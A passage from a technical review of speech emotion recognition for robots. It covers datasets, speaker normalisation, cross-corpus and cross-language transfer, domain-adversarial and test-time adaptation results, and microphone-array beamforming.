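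The BERSt dataset comes closest to testing raised voices at a distance. Tuttösí and colleagues had 98 professional actors record themselves at home on their own smartphones, without trying to avoid background noise. Each actor placed the phone in 19 positions, from next to the face to the far side of a wall, sometimes in a bag or face down on a cushion. For each position, an app gave the actor a phrase and one of seven emotions, and the actor spoke, shouted and screamed the phrase. The phrases are nonsense, such as "ripped ocean jumper", so the words give almost no hint of the emotion. After cleaning, the dataset has 4,526 clips, or about 3.75 hours of audio.

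The emotion labels are the emotions the app prompted the actors to express. No listeners have checked whether the actors conveyed them, and the people who cleaned the data noticed that much of the acted sadness was loud sobbing, which is easy to confuse with joy or anger.

Three recognisers built on wav2vec 2.0 did badly at classifying seven emotions, for which chance is an unweighted average recall (UAR) of 14.3%. The best, Wagner and colleagues' model with a classifier that Tuttösí and colleagues trained on BERSt, scored 32.1%. A version that adds a second network scored 23.3%, and a model trained only on IEMOCAP scored 20.7%.

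These scores are low even allowing for the unchecked labels, but 100% is not the right benchmark because human listeners also make mistakes. Alhinti and colleagues tested seven emotions and found that listeners recognized the intended one 56% of the time for typical speakers who were not actors. The researchers cite 66% for the four actors in SAVEE. Both sets of speech were recorded in studios, so listeners might find BERSt harder.

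Shouting had a clearer effect than distance. Given four options (anger, joy, neutral and sadness), the IEMOCAP model labelled most clips as anger. It labelled only two clips as sadness, and both were joy. Its F-score for neutral speech was much lower when the actors shouted. The two other recognisers were also less accurate on neutral and sad clips when the speech was shouted, although the one with the added network improved on most of the high-arousal emotions. These models evidently treat a strained voice as a sign of strong emotion, so a robot could classify a person calling calmly from across the kitchen as angry.

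Scores changed little with distance until the phone was outside the room, but this is weak evidence that the models can handle distance. They were already doing poorly with the phone next to the actor, so their accuracy could not fall much further.

Shouting on request also differs slightly from the Lombard effect. The shouted clips are louder and higher in pitch, as Lombard speech is, but their pitch range is slightly wider, whereas Tuttösí and colleagues note that it usually narrows in Lombard speech. They suggest that the acted emotion explains the difference. Measuring how real background noise changes a speaker's voice, and how that change affects an emotion recogniser, requires recordings of people who can hear the noise.

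### Speaker normalisation

The simplest remedy for differences between speakers is to normalise each feature with the mean $\mu_s$ and standard deviation $\sigma_s$ of the speaker's own recordings, instead of those of the whole training set. A naturally high-pitched voice then no longer looks excited, because its pitch is measured relative to the speaker's own mean. The method needs no emotion labels, but it needs recordings of each speaker and a way to tell who is speaking, so that a visitor's voice isn't compared with the average for the robot's owner.

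Baah-Mensah and Owusu cite results from the original study of their wav2vec 2.0 recogniser, by Pepino, Riera and Ferrer. On RAVDESS, accuracy for new speakers was 75.7% with one normalisation for everyone and 84.3% with separate normalisation for each speaker. The higher figure is almost the same as the 84.7% that Baah-Mensah and Owusu measured when test speakers were also in the training data, which suggests that much of this model's gain from training on a speaker comes from learning the speaker's baseline.

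The paper classifies the speaker-normalised score as leaked because it uses statistics from the test recordings. That is right for a claim about speakers the robot has never heard. But a robot that lives with someone can collect unlabelled recordings of that person, so it can legitimately use the method. The gain from normalisation is uncertain because the split left only two actors for testing.

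RAVDESS is also unusually favourable for subtracting each speaker's mean. It has 60 clips per actor, spread over eight emotions, so the mean lies in the middle of the actor's range. A robot that has just met someone has only one utterance, and subtracting a mean computed from that utterance alone removes the emotional information the robot is meant to measure.

In the invented pitch example, accuracy rises from 64% to 76% if the robot first hears one calm utterance from the speaker and sets its threshold from that. With five calm utterances it reaches 82%, close to the 84% for a known voice. But if the person was excited during all five, the baseline is 30 hertz too high and accuracy drops to 59%, worse than with no normalisation. If someone arrives upset and stays upset, the robot would likewise treat their upset voice as their calm one.

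A cautious robot can start from the population average and let the person's own recordings take over gradually:

$$\mu = \frac{n\,\bar{x}_s + m\,\mu_0}{n+m}$$

Here $\bar{x}_s$ is the mean over the $n$ utterances heard so far, $\mu_0$ is the average over all training speakers, and $m$ sets how slowly the robot's estimate moves from $\mu_0$ toward $\bar{x}_s$. The standard deviation $\sigma_s$ needs similar treatment, because after an hour of calm conversation it is small, and dividing by it makes a slight rise in pitch look like an outburst.

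### Personalisation from labelled recordings

Normalisation can shift and rescale a person's features, but the model needs labelled examples to learn that a particular person goes quiet when angry. Alhinti and colleagues' personal classifiers used 64 examples per speaker, covering every emotion. A robot would not have these when it first meets someone.

More recent methods try to adapt with only a handful of examples from each speaker. *Few-shot Personalization via In-Context Learning for Speech Emotion Recognition* (2025) proposes including the examples in a speech-language model's input, so that the model adapts without changing its weights. This suits a robot in one respect, because the robot could store a few clips per person without retraining the model.

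The robot still needs labelled speech. It could ask a new user to say a sentence in several moods, but many of Borre and colleagues' participants found this unnatural or forced, and several said it was hard to express an emotion they weren't feeling. A few ordinary sentences in a calm voice are easier to get and are enough for a baseline. The robot can collect examples of anger or distress only when they occur and someone confirms them.

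Some work on personalisation adapts to the listener rather than the speaker. *Meta-PerSER* (2025) adapts a recogniser to one annotator, using a few clips that the annotator has labelled. A care home could use this to make a robot's predictions agree more closely with an experienced nurse's judgement, but it wouldn't help the robot recognise emotion in an unfamiliar resident's voice.

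## Does a model carry over to another corpus or language, and does unlabelled adaptation help?

Holding out speakers tests a model on new voices while the microphones, sentences and raters stay the same. In a cross-corpus test, a model trained on one corpus is tested on another, so nearly everything changes. This is much closer to what a robot faces on its first day in a home. Models usually do badly on cross-corpus tests, and several methods try to improve their performance with unlabelled recordings from the new conditions, which a robot can collect by listening.

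### What differs between two corpora

*VoxEmo* (Zhang, Chou and colleagues, 2026) describes 35 emotion corpora in 15 languages. Actors recorded 28 of them, and the other seven come from podcasts, television and online media. The corpora have between 3 and 14 emotion classes. In 24 of the acted corpora, the only label is the emotion the actor was meant to express, whereas all seven natural corpora use listeners' judgements. Moving a model from acted to natural speech therefore nearly always changes what a label means as well as how people talk.

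The same emotion label can cover different kinds of speech in different corpora. In *Cross-Corpus Acoustic Emotion Recognition*, Schuller, Vlasenko and colleagues (2015) summarise a 2010 study in which they sorted the emotions of six corpora into high and low arousal. They classed neutral speech as low arousal in a Danish acted corpus but as high arousal in AVIC, a corpus of spontaneous conversations, because neutral speakers in AVIC sounded livelier. A model trained to recognise neutral speech in one of these corpora will misclassify it in the other, even if the recording quality is perfect.

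### Cross-corpus scores since 2010

Schuller and colleagues published the first large test of this kind in 2010. They used support vector machines, a standard classifier before deep networks, with 1,406 hand-crafted features. They tried 23 combinations of training and test corpora, every possible selection of shared emotions and four ways of normalising the features, which gave 1,820 results.

On acted or deliberately induced emotions, the average scores were clearly above chance, but only some two-way decisions were judged good enough for real use, with an error rate of about 20%. On SmartKom, German speech that people produced spontaneously while using a computer system, scores were only slightly above chance. SmartKom is a hard target because about 79% of its 2,775 turns are neutral, many contain noise, and the labels are based on more than the sound.

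Normalising each speaker's features separately worked best. Schuller and colleagues measured how far each method fell short of the best result in each test, so a method that was always best would score 0. For unweighted average recall (UAR), the shortfall was 0.98 without normalisation, 0.82 when normalising by corpus and 0.36 when normalising by speaker. Each speaker appears in only one corpus, so normalising by speaker also removes any constant effect of the room and microphone. The small gain from normalising by corpus suggests that these effects were a minor part of the problem.

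VoxEmo shows how a much newer model does. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2-Audio, an audio-language model, on one of four English corpora and tested it on all four. CREMA-D contains acted sentences from 91 speakers, and MELD contains television dialogue. The number of emotions is six for CREMA-D, four for IEMOCAP, seven for MELD and eight for MSP-Podcast. The macro F-scores, in per cent, were:

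| Fine-tuned on | CREMA-D | IEMOCAP | MELD | MSP-Podcast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CREMA-D | 91.1 | 79.9 | 30.7 | 25.8 |
| IEMOCAP | 76.8 | 82.4 | 24.7 | 31.5 |
| MELD | 86.6 | 81.6 | 39.3 | 34.1 |
| MSP-Podcast | 78.6 | 68.1 | 30.8 | 29.2 |

The test corpus affected scores more than the training corpus did. Every version scored at least 76.8 on CREMA-D and at most 39.3 on the television and podcast speech. The model trained on MELD scored higher on MSP-Podcast than the one trained on MSP-Podcast.

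These figures may overstate Qwen2-Audio's performance, because its makers have not disclosed its training data, which could include some of the test clips. A second model, Audio Flamingo 3, did much worse. Fine-tuning it on a different corpus worked better than asking the untuned model for the emotion in only 3 of 12 cases, and training on MSP-Podcast lowered its CREMA-D score by 23.2 points. Zhang and colleagues suspect that their training settings did not suit the model.

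With frozen features, accuracy on a new corpus depends heavily on the choice of pre-trained model. In *EmoBox*, Ma, Chen and colleagues (2024) tested ten models on four corpora with 240 clips each, split equally among four emotions. Averaged over the 12 cross-corpus pairs, accuracy was 47% for the large Whisper encoder, 38% for the large WavLM and 28% for the base-size wav2vec 2.0, compared with 25% for guessing. Whisper's lead is surprising after its weak results on children's emotions. However, the Whisper encoder was about twice as large as WavLM, and Ma and colleagues took features only from each model's last layer, which may not be the best layer for emotion. They also kept only clips on which another emotion recogniser agreed with the label, so ordinary clips would probably be harder.

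Phukan, Akhtar and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Cross-Corpus Speech Emotion Recognition Benchmarking*, got the best results from TRILLsson, a model pre-trained to represent how people speak instead of what they say. A small network trained on TRILLsson features from EMO-DB, the German acted corpus, classified 54.8% of CREMA-D clips correctly. With the seven other pre-trained models, including Whisper and WavLM, accuracy ranged from 20% to 37%. All five of their corpora are acted, so this advantage may not extend to natural speech, where words help more.

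### How much of the fall is due to the transfer?

A model's score on its own corpus is a poor reference point for a cross-corpus score, because some corpora are much harder than others. Write $U_{s\to t}$ for the UAR of a model that trains on source $s$ and is tested on target $t$. The loss due to the transfer is

$$U_{t\to t}-U_{s\to t}$$

which compares two models on the same target clips.

Results from Kaloga and Kodrasi (2026), in *Discriminator-Free Adversarial Domain Adaptation for Robust Speech Classification*, show why a transferred model should be compared with one trained on the target corpus. With four emotions, their model trained on CREMA-D scored 86.4% on that corpus and 39.2% on MSP-Podcast, but a model trained on MSP-Podcast itself scored only 37.4% there. The transfer did not lower the score; natural speech was hard for a small network on frozen features. With six emotions,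 a model trained on EMO-DB scored 92.5% on that corpus and 30.9% on CREMA-D, where a model trained on CREMA-D scored 75.2%. Chance is 16.7%, so the transferred model lost about three quarters of the CREMA-D model's margin over chance.

### A change of language

Going from EMO-DB to CREMA-D changes the sentences, actors and studio as well as the language (German to English). Halmai and Gosztolya (2026), in *How Language-Independent Are Emotional Attributes?*, came closer to isolating language. They trained WavLM on 104 hours of MSP-Podcast and tested it on BIIC-Podcast, the Taiwanese Mandarin corpus, which uses the same labelling procedure. On the development set, the model's CCC was only about 0.05 to 0.1 lower for arousal and valence than that of a model trained on 102 hours of Mandarin, and nearly equal for dominance (0.293 and 0.307).

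Fine-tuning the English model on a small amount of labelled Mandarin brought it level with the model trained on all the Mandarin data. For arousal, about two hours were enough, and ten hours gave a CCC of 0.548 on the test set, against 0.554 for the model trained on all the data. Valence needed 20 hours, which gave 0.274 against 0.271.

Performance on valence was low even after 102 hours of Mandarin. Halmai and Gosztolya suggest this is because WavLM was pre-trained mostly on English. Their explanation fits the evidence that large models infer valence partly from words, since a model trained on little Mandarin has had less chance to learn Mandarin words. Arousal depends more on loudness and pitch, which work similarly in the two languages. *Speech Emotion Recognition Across Languages* (2026) cites earlier studies suggesting that people lose less accuracy than models when the language changes.

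A few hours of labelled speech could therefore improve recognition considerably for a robot sold in a new country, provided that the recordings otherwise resemble the training corpus. Labelling each clip takes several raters, so researchers also look for methods that need no labels.

### Domain-adversarial training

Unsupervised domain adaptation uses labelled source clips and unlabelled target clips. In its best-known form, domain-adversarial training, the model learns features that are useful for emotion but don't reveal which corpus a clip came from. *Domain Adversarial for Acoustic Emotion Recognition* (2018) applied the method to emotion, using a design that Ganin and colleagues had proposed, the domain-adversarial neural network (DANN). It has three parts:

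- an encoder $f$, which turns a clip $x$ into a vector $f(x)$
- an emotion classifier $c$, which turns the vector into emotion probabilities
- a domain discriminator $d$, which estimates the probability that the vector came from a source clip

Each training step takes some clips from both domains. The classifier learns only from the source clips, since the target has no labels, and its error there is the ordinary classification loss $L_{\text{cls}}$. The discriminator looks at the vectors of all the clips, and its loss is

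$$L_{\text{dom}} = -\underset{\text{source}}{\text{mean}}\,\log d(f(x))\;-\;\underset{\text{target}}{\text{mean}}\,\log\bigl(1-d(f(x))\bigr)$$

where each mean runs over the clips of that domain. If the discriminator identifies every domain with certainty, the loss is 0. If the two sets of vectors look identical, its best answer is always 0.5, and the loss is $2\ln 2$, or about 1.39.

The whole objective combines both losses:

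$$\min_{f,c}\max_{d}\;\bigl\{L_{\text{cls}}(f,c)-\lambda L_{\text{dom}}(f,d)\bigr\}$$

The discriminator is trained to minimize $L_{\text{dom}}$, while the encoder is trained to maximize it without harming emotion classification. The weight $\lambda$ sets how strongly the encoder is trained to remove domain information. Training usually starts with $\lambda$ near 0 and raises it to 1, because the gradients from an untrained discriminator are useless to the encoder.

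A gradient reversal layer between the encoder and discriminator achieves both aims in a single step. It passes the vector forward unchanged, but on the way back it flips the sign of the gradient, which determines the direction in which each weight moves. The discriminator's weights therefore move to separate the domains better, while the encoder's weights move to make them harder to separate.

Making the source and target domains indistinguishable doesn't guarantee correct emotion labels. Suppose the source contains equal numbers of four emotions, while 46% of the target clips are neutral, as in MSP-Podcast's Test 2. If the encoder aligns the two sets perfectly and the classifier is accurate on the source, it will label only 25% of the target clips as neutral. The classifier must then mislabel at least 21% of the target clips. The same problem arises in a household where most speech is neutral.

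Kaloga and Kodrasi also tested a class-aware variant, the conditional domain-adversarial network (CDAN). Its discriminator receives the classifier's predictions along with the features, so it can compare, for example, source clips that sound angry with target clips that the model classifies as angry. This helps only if the initial predictions are good enough.

### DALN and the nuclear norm

Training a discriminator against an encoder can be unstable. If the discriminator becomes too good, its gradients shrink and the encoder stops learning from them. Kaloga and Kodrasi therefore adapted a method from image classification, the discriminator-free adversarial learning network (DALN), in which the emotion classifier also serves as the discriminator.

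DALN puts the predictions for a batch of $B$ clips into a matrix, with one row per clip and one column per emotion. It computes the nuclear norm of this matrix, the sum of its singular values, written $\lVert P\rVert_\star$. For a matrix with two rows and two columns, there is a shortcut:

$$\lVert P\rVert_\star=\sqrt{\text{sum of squared entries}+2\,|\det P|}$$

Take two clips and two emotions, and compare three sets of predictions:

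$$P_1=\begin{pmatrix}0.9&0.1\\0.1&0.9\end{pmatrix},\quad P_2=\begin{pmatrix}0.9&0.1\\0.9&0.1\end{pmatrix},\quad P_3=\begin{pmatrix}0.5&0.5\\0.5&0.5\end{pmatrix}$$

In $P_1$ the predictions are confident and varied. The squared entries add up to 1.64 and the determinant is 0.8, so the norm is $\sqrt{1.64 + 2 \times 0.8} = 1.8$. In $P_2$ the predictions are equally confident, but both clips get the same emotion, so the determinant is 0 and the norm drops to $\sqrt{1.64} \approx 1.28$. In $P_3$ the model is undecided about both clips, and the norm is 1.

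A model is typically more confident and varied on its own corpus than on a new one. DALN measures this gap as

$$L_{\text{nwd}}=\frac{\lVert P_s\rVert_\star-\lVert P_t\rVert_\star}{B}$$

with $P_s$ for the source predictions and $P_t$ for the target predictions. If the source batch gives $P_1$ and the target batch gives $P_3$, the gap is (1.8 − 1) / 2 = 0.4. The objective is

$$\min_{f,c}\;\bigl\{L_{\text{cls}}(f,c)+\lambda\max_{c}L_{\text{nwd}}(f,c)\bigr\}$$

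Gradient reversal again trains the classifier to widen the gap and the encoder to close it. To close it, the encoder must produce features on which target predictions are as confident and varied as source predictions.

The nuclear norm does not measure whether the predictions are right. Swapping the two rows of $P_1$ makes both answers wrong, but the norm remains 1.8. Also, if every clip in a batch is neutral, the correct predictions look like $P_2$, but DALN will still push the model to predict a variety of emotions. A robot in a quiet home would collect many such batches.

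### Results on frozen HuBERT features

Kaloga and Kodrasi took features from the twelfth of 24 transformer layers of the frozen large HuBERT model. They summarised each clip by the mean and standard deviation of its features over time, and trained only a small network on these statistics. No speaker appeared in both training and test data, and they averaged the results over three training runs.

The first set of tests used three English corpora and the emotions anger, happiness, neutral and sadness. The last three columns of the table give the change in UAR, in percentage points, from adapting the model.

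| Source → target | Trained on target | Unadapted | DANN | CDAN | DALN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CREMA-D → IEMOCAP | 66.4 | 50.1 | +5.3 | +6.8 | +7.6 |
| CREMA-D → MSP-Podcast | 37.4 | 39.2 | −2.3 | −0.5 | −0.3 |
| IEMOCAP → CREMA-D | 86.4 | 57.6 | +0.8 | +7.3 | +16.7 |
| IEMOCAP → MSP-Podcast | 37.4 | 38.5 | −1.1 | +0.3 | +1.2 |
| MSP-Podcast → CREMA-D | 86.4 | 36.8 | −6.5 | −8.1 | +4.0 |
| MSP-Podcast → IEMOCAP | 66.4 | 38.0 | +3.4 | +6.8 | +14.4 |
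| Average | 63.4 | 43.4 | −0.1 | +2.1 | +7.3 |

DALN did best in all six cases and recovered on average 7.3 of the 20 points lost in transfer. Standard adversarial training gave no improvement on average. DALN made little difference in the two adaptations to MSP-Podcast, the only natural corpus, because the unadapted models already matched the one trained on MSP-Podcast. Robots also have to deal with natural speech, and if a model scores low because the task itself is hard for it, adaptation can't raise the score.

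The second set of tests was cross-lingual and used acted corpora in French (CaFE), English (CREMA-D), German (EMO-DB) and Italian (EMOVO). For each pair of corpora, the tests used the six or seven emotions that both share.

| Source → target | Trained on target | Unadapted | DANN | CDAN | DALN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CaFE → CREMA-D | 75.2 | 29.4 | +5.2 | +22.3 | +11.1 |
| CaFE → EMO-DB | 92.5 | 51.3 | −25.6 | −0.1 | +13.2 |
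| CaFE → EMOVO | 60.4 | 34.5 | −2.6 | +2.8 | +8.5 |
| CREMA-D → CaFE | 73.9 | 42.6 | −12.1 | −9.6 | −3.5 |
| CREMA-D → EMO-DB | 92.5 | 58.0 | −6.7 | −6.9 | +6.5 |
| CREMA-D → EMOVO | 62.8 | 42.0 | −1.8 | −6.9 | −7.9 |
| EMO-DB → CaFE | 72.0 | 30.2 | −12.1 | −2.5 | −3.1 |
| EMO-DB → CREMA-D | 75.2 | 30.9 | −10.9 | −7.4 | +2.9 |
| EMO-DB → EMOVO | 67.3 | 49.3 | −18.2 | −9.8 | −2.4 |
| EMOVO → CaFE | 72.5 | 37.1 | −11.3 | +4.2 | +7.8 |
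| EMOVO → CREMA-D | 75.2 | 32.1 | +12.1 | +7.2 | +14.1 |
| EMOVO → EMO-DB | 92.5 | 72.1 | −14.4 | +4.4 | +13.2 |
| Average | 76.0 | 42.5 | −8.2 | −0.2 | +5.0 |

The transfer loss here averages 33.5 points, and DALN recovers about 15% of it. The model that scored 92.5% on EMO-DB and 30.9% on CREMA-D reaches only 33.8% on CREMA-D after adaptation. DALN made four of the twelve transfers worse, and standard adversarial training made ten worse, by as much as 25.6 points.

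Kaloga and Kodrasi report that DALN's advantage over DANN is statistically significant within English (p = 0.029) and across languages (p = 0.002). Its advantage over CDAN is significant across languages (p = 0.024) but borderline within English (p = 0.058), although DALN did better in all six comparisons. They call these tests exploratory because the pairs share corpora and are not independent.

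For someone deploying a robot, the more useful comparison is between DALN and no adaptation. The same type of test on the changes in the tables gives p-values of about 0.05 within English and 0.04 across languages, so the evidence that DALN helps at all is weaker than the comparison with DANN suggests. Results also varied by about 3 points between training runs, more than half the average cross-language gain.

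### Results in added noise

For a robot, the most relevant tests are those in which only the noise changes. Kaloga and Kodrasi mixed recordings of a living room, a meeting room, a cafeteria and street traffic into each corpus at five SNRs from 0 to 20 dB. They adapted each clean model separately to the 20 resulting conditions. The averages, sorted by DALN's gain, were:

| Corpus | Clean | Noisy | Lost to noise | DANN | CDAN | DALN |
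|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CaFE | 72.6 | 37.1 | 35.5 | 0.0 | +12.3 | +15.5 |
| IEMOCAP | 66.4 | 56.4 | 10.0 | +4.9 | +5.3 | +5.4 |
| EmoFilm-EN | 63.0 | 48.5 | 14.5 | +3.1 | +4.2 | +4.8 |
| MSP-Podcast | 37.4 | 33.6 | 3.8 | +1.8 | +2.8 | +3.3 |
| EMOVO | 60.5 | 49.0 | 11.5 | −3.9 | −0.4 | +3.0 |
| CREMA-D | 75.2 | 54.4 | 20.8 | +5.4 | +1.9 | +0.2 |
| EMO-DB | 91.7 | 76.9 | 14.8 | −19.6 | −11.9 | −4.4 |
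| Average | 66.7 | 50.8 | 15.8 | −1.2 | +2.0 | +4.0 |

Noise lowered the mean UAR by 15.8 points, from 66.7% to 50.8%, and DALN recovered 4.0 of those points, about a quarter. CaFE alone accounts for over half of the total gain. On the other six corpora, DALN recovered an average of 2.1 of the 12.6 points lost to noise, about a sixth.

On EMO-DB, all three methods made the noisy scores worse. DALN lowered them by 4.4 points and DANN by 19.6, a larger drop than the noise had caused. EMO-DB's small size alone doesn't explain this, because scores improved on EmoFilm-EN, a set of film clips with fewer utterances (343 against 535).

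DALN's advantage in noise is not statistically significant over DANN (p = 0.131), CDAN (p = 0.141) or the unadapted model (p ≈ 0.13). A real average benefit of a few points would be hard to confirm with only seven corpora and such varied results. DALN did better on a two-class task, recognising Parkinson's disease in Spanish speech, where noise reduced accuracy from 86.3% to 62.1% and DALN restored 14.6 points.

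These conditions were favourable for adaptation. The target was the source corpus with noise added, so the emotions occurred in the same proportions and the speakers came from the same group. There was no echo or robot noise. The comparison also omits noise augmentation, the most obvious alternative, which keeps the emotion labels. On the iCub, augmentation restored 45% of the UAR that the recurrent network had lost. The networks and the noise differ too much to rank the two methods. But anyone who can record a noise can also mix it into labelled clips, so unlabelled adaptation is worth using against noise only if it beats augmentation.

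### Negative transfer and tuning without labels

Negative transfer is adaptation that makes a model worse. Across Kaloga and Kodrasi's 25 averages (6 within English, 12 across languages and 7 in noise), it occurred 15 times with DANN, 11 times with CDAN and 6 times with DALN. It can occur in cross-corpus tests because the source and target have different proportions of emotions, but the proportions were the same in the noise tests. In those tests, the encoder may have matched one emotion in the source to a different one in the target, a mistake that neither the discriminator nor the nuclear norm can detect.

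A robot can't easily detect the mistake either. Its target recordings have no labels, so it can't calculate accuracy before and after adaptation. It also can't use the model's confidence to estimate accuracy, because DALN trains the model to make confident predictions on the target recordings whether or not those predictions are correct.

Choosing the settings raises the same difficulty. The weight $\lambda$ determines how strongly the model adapts, and the best value depends on the target. Kaloga and Kodrasi chose it by performance on held-out source clips, which keeps the test fair because no target labels influence the result. But a value that works very well on the source can harm performance on the target. Papers that tune on target labels avoid this problem only in their reported results, since a robot's owner can't do the same.

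A labelled test set would show whether unlabelled adaptation helped, but it would have to be fairly large. If adaptation changes whether the answer is right for one clip in five, and the net gain is 5 points, detecting that gain with 80% probability takes about 600 labelled clips. Large damage, such as DANN's loss of 25.6 points, would show up with far fewer. In Halmai and Gosztolya's Mandarin data, 600 clips are about an hour and a quarter of speech, and two labelled hours were enough to bring the English model's arousal predictions up to the Mandarin level. Someone who can label enough speech to check unlabelled adaptation is therefore close to having enough labels to train on instead.

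### Test-time adaptation on a robot

DANN and DALN need the labelled source corpus during adaptation. A robot would have to store the corpus or send its recordings to a server, which raises privacy concerns. Test-time adaptation avoids this by adjusting the trained model while it is in use, using only the incoming unlabelled speech.

Dong, Jia and Dang (2026), in *Test Time Adaptation for Speech Emotion Recognition*, compared 11 such methods on a recogniser built on wav2vec 2.0. Some of them, such as Tent, minimise the entropy of the predictions,

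$$H(p)=-\sum_{k=1}^{K}p_k\log p_k$$

which is 0 when the model gives one emotion a probability of 1 and largest when it is completely undecided. Minimising it makes the model more certain. Others, such as CoTTA, train on pseudo-labels, meaning the model's own predictions. A slowly changing copy of the model supplies the labels, so that one bad batch doesn't immediately spoil them.

The remaining methods don't calculate gradients. T3A collects the target clips with the most confident predictions, averages their features for each emotion, and assigns new clips to the emotion whose average fits best. LAME adjusts the predictions so that clips with similar features get similar predictions. FOA adds a few adjustable vectors to the model's input and searches for values that lower the prediction entropy and bring the mean and spread of the target features closer to those of the source.

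The table shows accuracy in per cent for five of the methods. The two columns for new speakers use a single corpus each.

| Method | New speakers, IEMOCAP | New speakers, RAVDESS | Scripted to improvised | IEMOCAP to RAVDESS | RAVDESS to IEMOCAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.1 | 72.5 | 51.3 | 37.8 | 50.0 |
| Tent | 66.6 | 72.5 | 50.8 | 37.4 | 50.0 |
| CoTTA | 66.7 | 69.6 | 51.1 | 32.7 | 50.0 |
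| T3A | 67.1 | 72.5 | 51.1 | 43.8 | 50.2 |
| LAME | 67.2 | 70.4 | 51.5 | 28.7 | 49.6 |
| FOA | 67.6 | 73.8 | 51.3 | 40.9 | 49.4 |

Most of the changes are negligible. FOA's gain for new speakers on RAVDESS amounts to about three of the 240 test clips. No method gained more than 0.2 points going from scripted to improvised scenes in IEMOCAP, the closest test of a move from acted to natural speech. The only substantial improvement was T3A's gain of 6 points from IEMOCAP to RAVDESS, a task on which LAME lost 9 points.

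LAME's score of 28.7% is almost exactly what a program would get by labelling every clip with the same emotion. Three of the four shared emotions each make up 28.6% of these RAVDESS clips, and LAME's macro F-score of 0.12 is close to the 0.11 that such a program would get. LAME pulls similar clips towards the same answer, so it seems to have pulled nearly all of them to one emotion, which could be mistaken for steady recognition on a robot.

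Dong and colleagues attribute the failure of entropy minimisation and pseudo-labels to the ambiguity of emotion. Both methods push the model to be certain of one answer for each clip. This suits speech recognition, where each clip has one correct transcript, but it is a mistake for the 18% of MSP-Podcast turns on which raters produced no winning emotion.

Running such methods on a robot brings further problems. Dong and colleagues adapted on batches of 32 clips, but a robot hears one utterance at a time, and entropy minimisation worked clearly worse on IEMOCAP with single clips. If the robot instead collects 32 utterances from one conversation, they all come from one person, often in one mood, and it may adapt to that mood. The acoustics also change as the robot moves, so an adjustment that suits the kitchen may be wrong in the hall.

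Memory also limits adaptation. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) notes that most speech methods send gradients back through the encoder, which takes far more memory than making predictions. Methods without gradients are easier to run on a robot's own computer. *EMO-TTA* (2025) proposes one for audio-language models. It only updates running statistics for each emotion and doesn't need to store a batch.

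Dong and colleagues used recorded corpora without added noise, and published tests of test-time adaptation for emotion on a physical robot are hard to find. Steady fan noise changes every clip similarly, so it should be easier to correct than the difference between acted and natural emotion, but they did not test this. Until someone does, a robot that adapts its model should keep a copy of the original, so that it can switch back if the adapted model starts labelling everyone with the same emotion.

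## How much can microphone arrays, simulated rooms and denoising restore?

A robot can remove some of the noise from a recording before the recogniser processes it, a step that adaptation to unlabelled speech leaves out. Its makers can also train the recogniser on labelled speech altered to sound as if it were recorded in the robot's surroundings. Researchers at the University of Chile and the University of Texas at Dallas tried both methods on a PR2 robot in a series of studies that began in 2023.

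### The PR2 recordings

Grágeda and colleagues played the MSP-Podcast test set, 21,560 speaking turns lasting more than 32 hours, through a studio loudspeaker 2 metres in front of the robot. Two more loudspeakers, also 2 metres away and 45 degrees to either side, played background noise. A Microsoft Kinect sensor on the robot's head recorded the mixture with four microphones in a row. The robot stood still in this first study, but in a larger one that followed, the researchers also recorded while it drove back and forth and turned its head.

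The larger study compared a network based on hand-crafted features with the robust version of wav2vec 2.0, fine-tuned following Wagner and colleagues. Trained on the original clips, the hand-crafted network had a mean CCC over arousal, dominance and valence of 0.416 on clean speech and 0.109 on recordings from the stationary robot, a drop of 74%. Wav2vec 2.0 fell from 0.541 to 0.348, a drop of 36%. Grágeda and colleagues attributed the difference to the noisy speech in wav2vec 2.0's pre-training, although the two networks also differ in nearly every other respect.

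### Delay-and-sum beamforming

Beamforming combines several microphones so that sound from one direction is favoured. It works because sound from the side reaches the microphones at slightly different times. If microphone $l$ is a distance $d_l$ from the reference microphone, the speaker is at an angle $\phi$ from straight ahead and $c$ is the speed of sound, the time difference is

$$\tau_l = \frac{d_l \sin\phi}{c}$$

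For two microphones 20 centimetres apart and a speaker 30 degrees to the side, the extra path is 10 centimetres. That takes 0.29 milliseconds, or nearly five samples at 16,000 per second. Delay-and-sum beamforming shifts each of the $L$ recordings $x_l$ by its own delay and averages them:

$$y(t) = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{l=1}^{L} x_l(t-\tau_l)$$

After the shift, the speech lines up across the recordings and keeps its full strength, while sound from other directions is out of step and partly cancels. If the noise at each microphone were independent, averaging the recordings would divide its power by the number of microphones, $L$, so four would raise the SNR by 6 dB. On the stationary PR2, the gain was only 2.9 dB, from 5.5 to 8.3 dB.

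A small array cancels little noise at low frequencies, where a sound wave is much longer than the array. If the same two microphones are aimed straight ahead, noise from 45 degrees reaches them 0.41 milliseconds apart. At 1,000 hertz that delay is about two fifths of a cycle, and averaging the two signals weakens the noise by 11 dB. At 200 hertz it is less than a tenth of a cycle, and averaging weakens the noise by only 0.3 dB. Many voices have their pitch near 200 hertz, so beamforming with an array this size does little to protect pitch, one of the cues that noise damages most.

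### MVDR beamforming

Delay-and-sum gives every microphone the same weight, whatever the noise is like. Minimum variance distortionless response (MVDR) beamforming calculates the weights from the noise itself, separately for each frequency. Its inputs are the steering vector $\mathbf{v}$, which describes how speech from the chosen direction reaches each microphone, and the noise covariance matrix $\Sigma$, which contains the noise power at each microphone and the degree to which the noise at each pair of microphones moves together. MVDR minimises the remaining noise power on condition that speech from the chosen direction passes through unchanged:

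$$\min_{\mathbf{w}}\;\mathbf{w}^H\Sigma\,\mathbf{w}\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbf{w}^H\mathbf{v}=1$$

The solution is

$$\mathbf{w} = \frac{\Sigma^{-1}\mathbf{v}}{\mathbf{v}^H\Sigma^{-1}\mathbf{v}}$$

where $H$ marks the conjugate transpose, which turns a column of complex numbers into a row and flips the sign of their imaginary parts.

Suppose two microphones receive the speech equally, but one sits next to a fan and picks up noise of power 4, while the other picks up independent noise of power 1. Equal weights leave noise of power 0.25 × 1 + 0.25 × 4 = 1.25. The MVDR weights are 0.8 for the quieter microphone and 0.2 for the noisier one, which leaves 0.64 × 1 + 0.04 × 4 = 0.8, about 2 dB less. If the noise is independent and equally strong at every microphone, MVDR gives the same result as delay-and-sum.

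$\Sigma$ is hard to estimate while someone is talking, because the microphones pick up speech and noise together. Grágeda and colleagues measured the noise just before and after each utterance and interpolated. If a motor starts mid-sentence, the weights will be wrong for that part.

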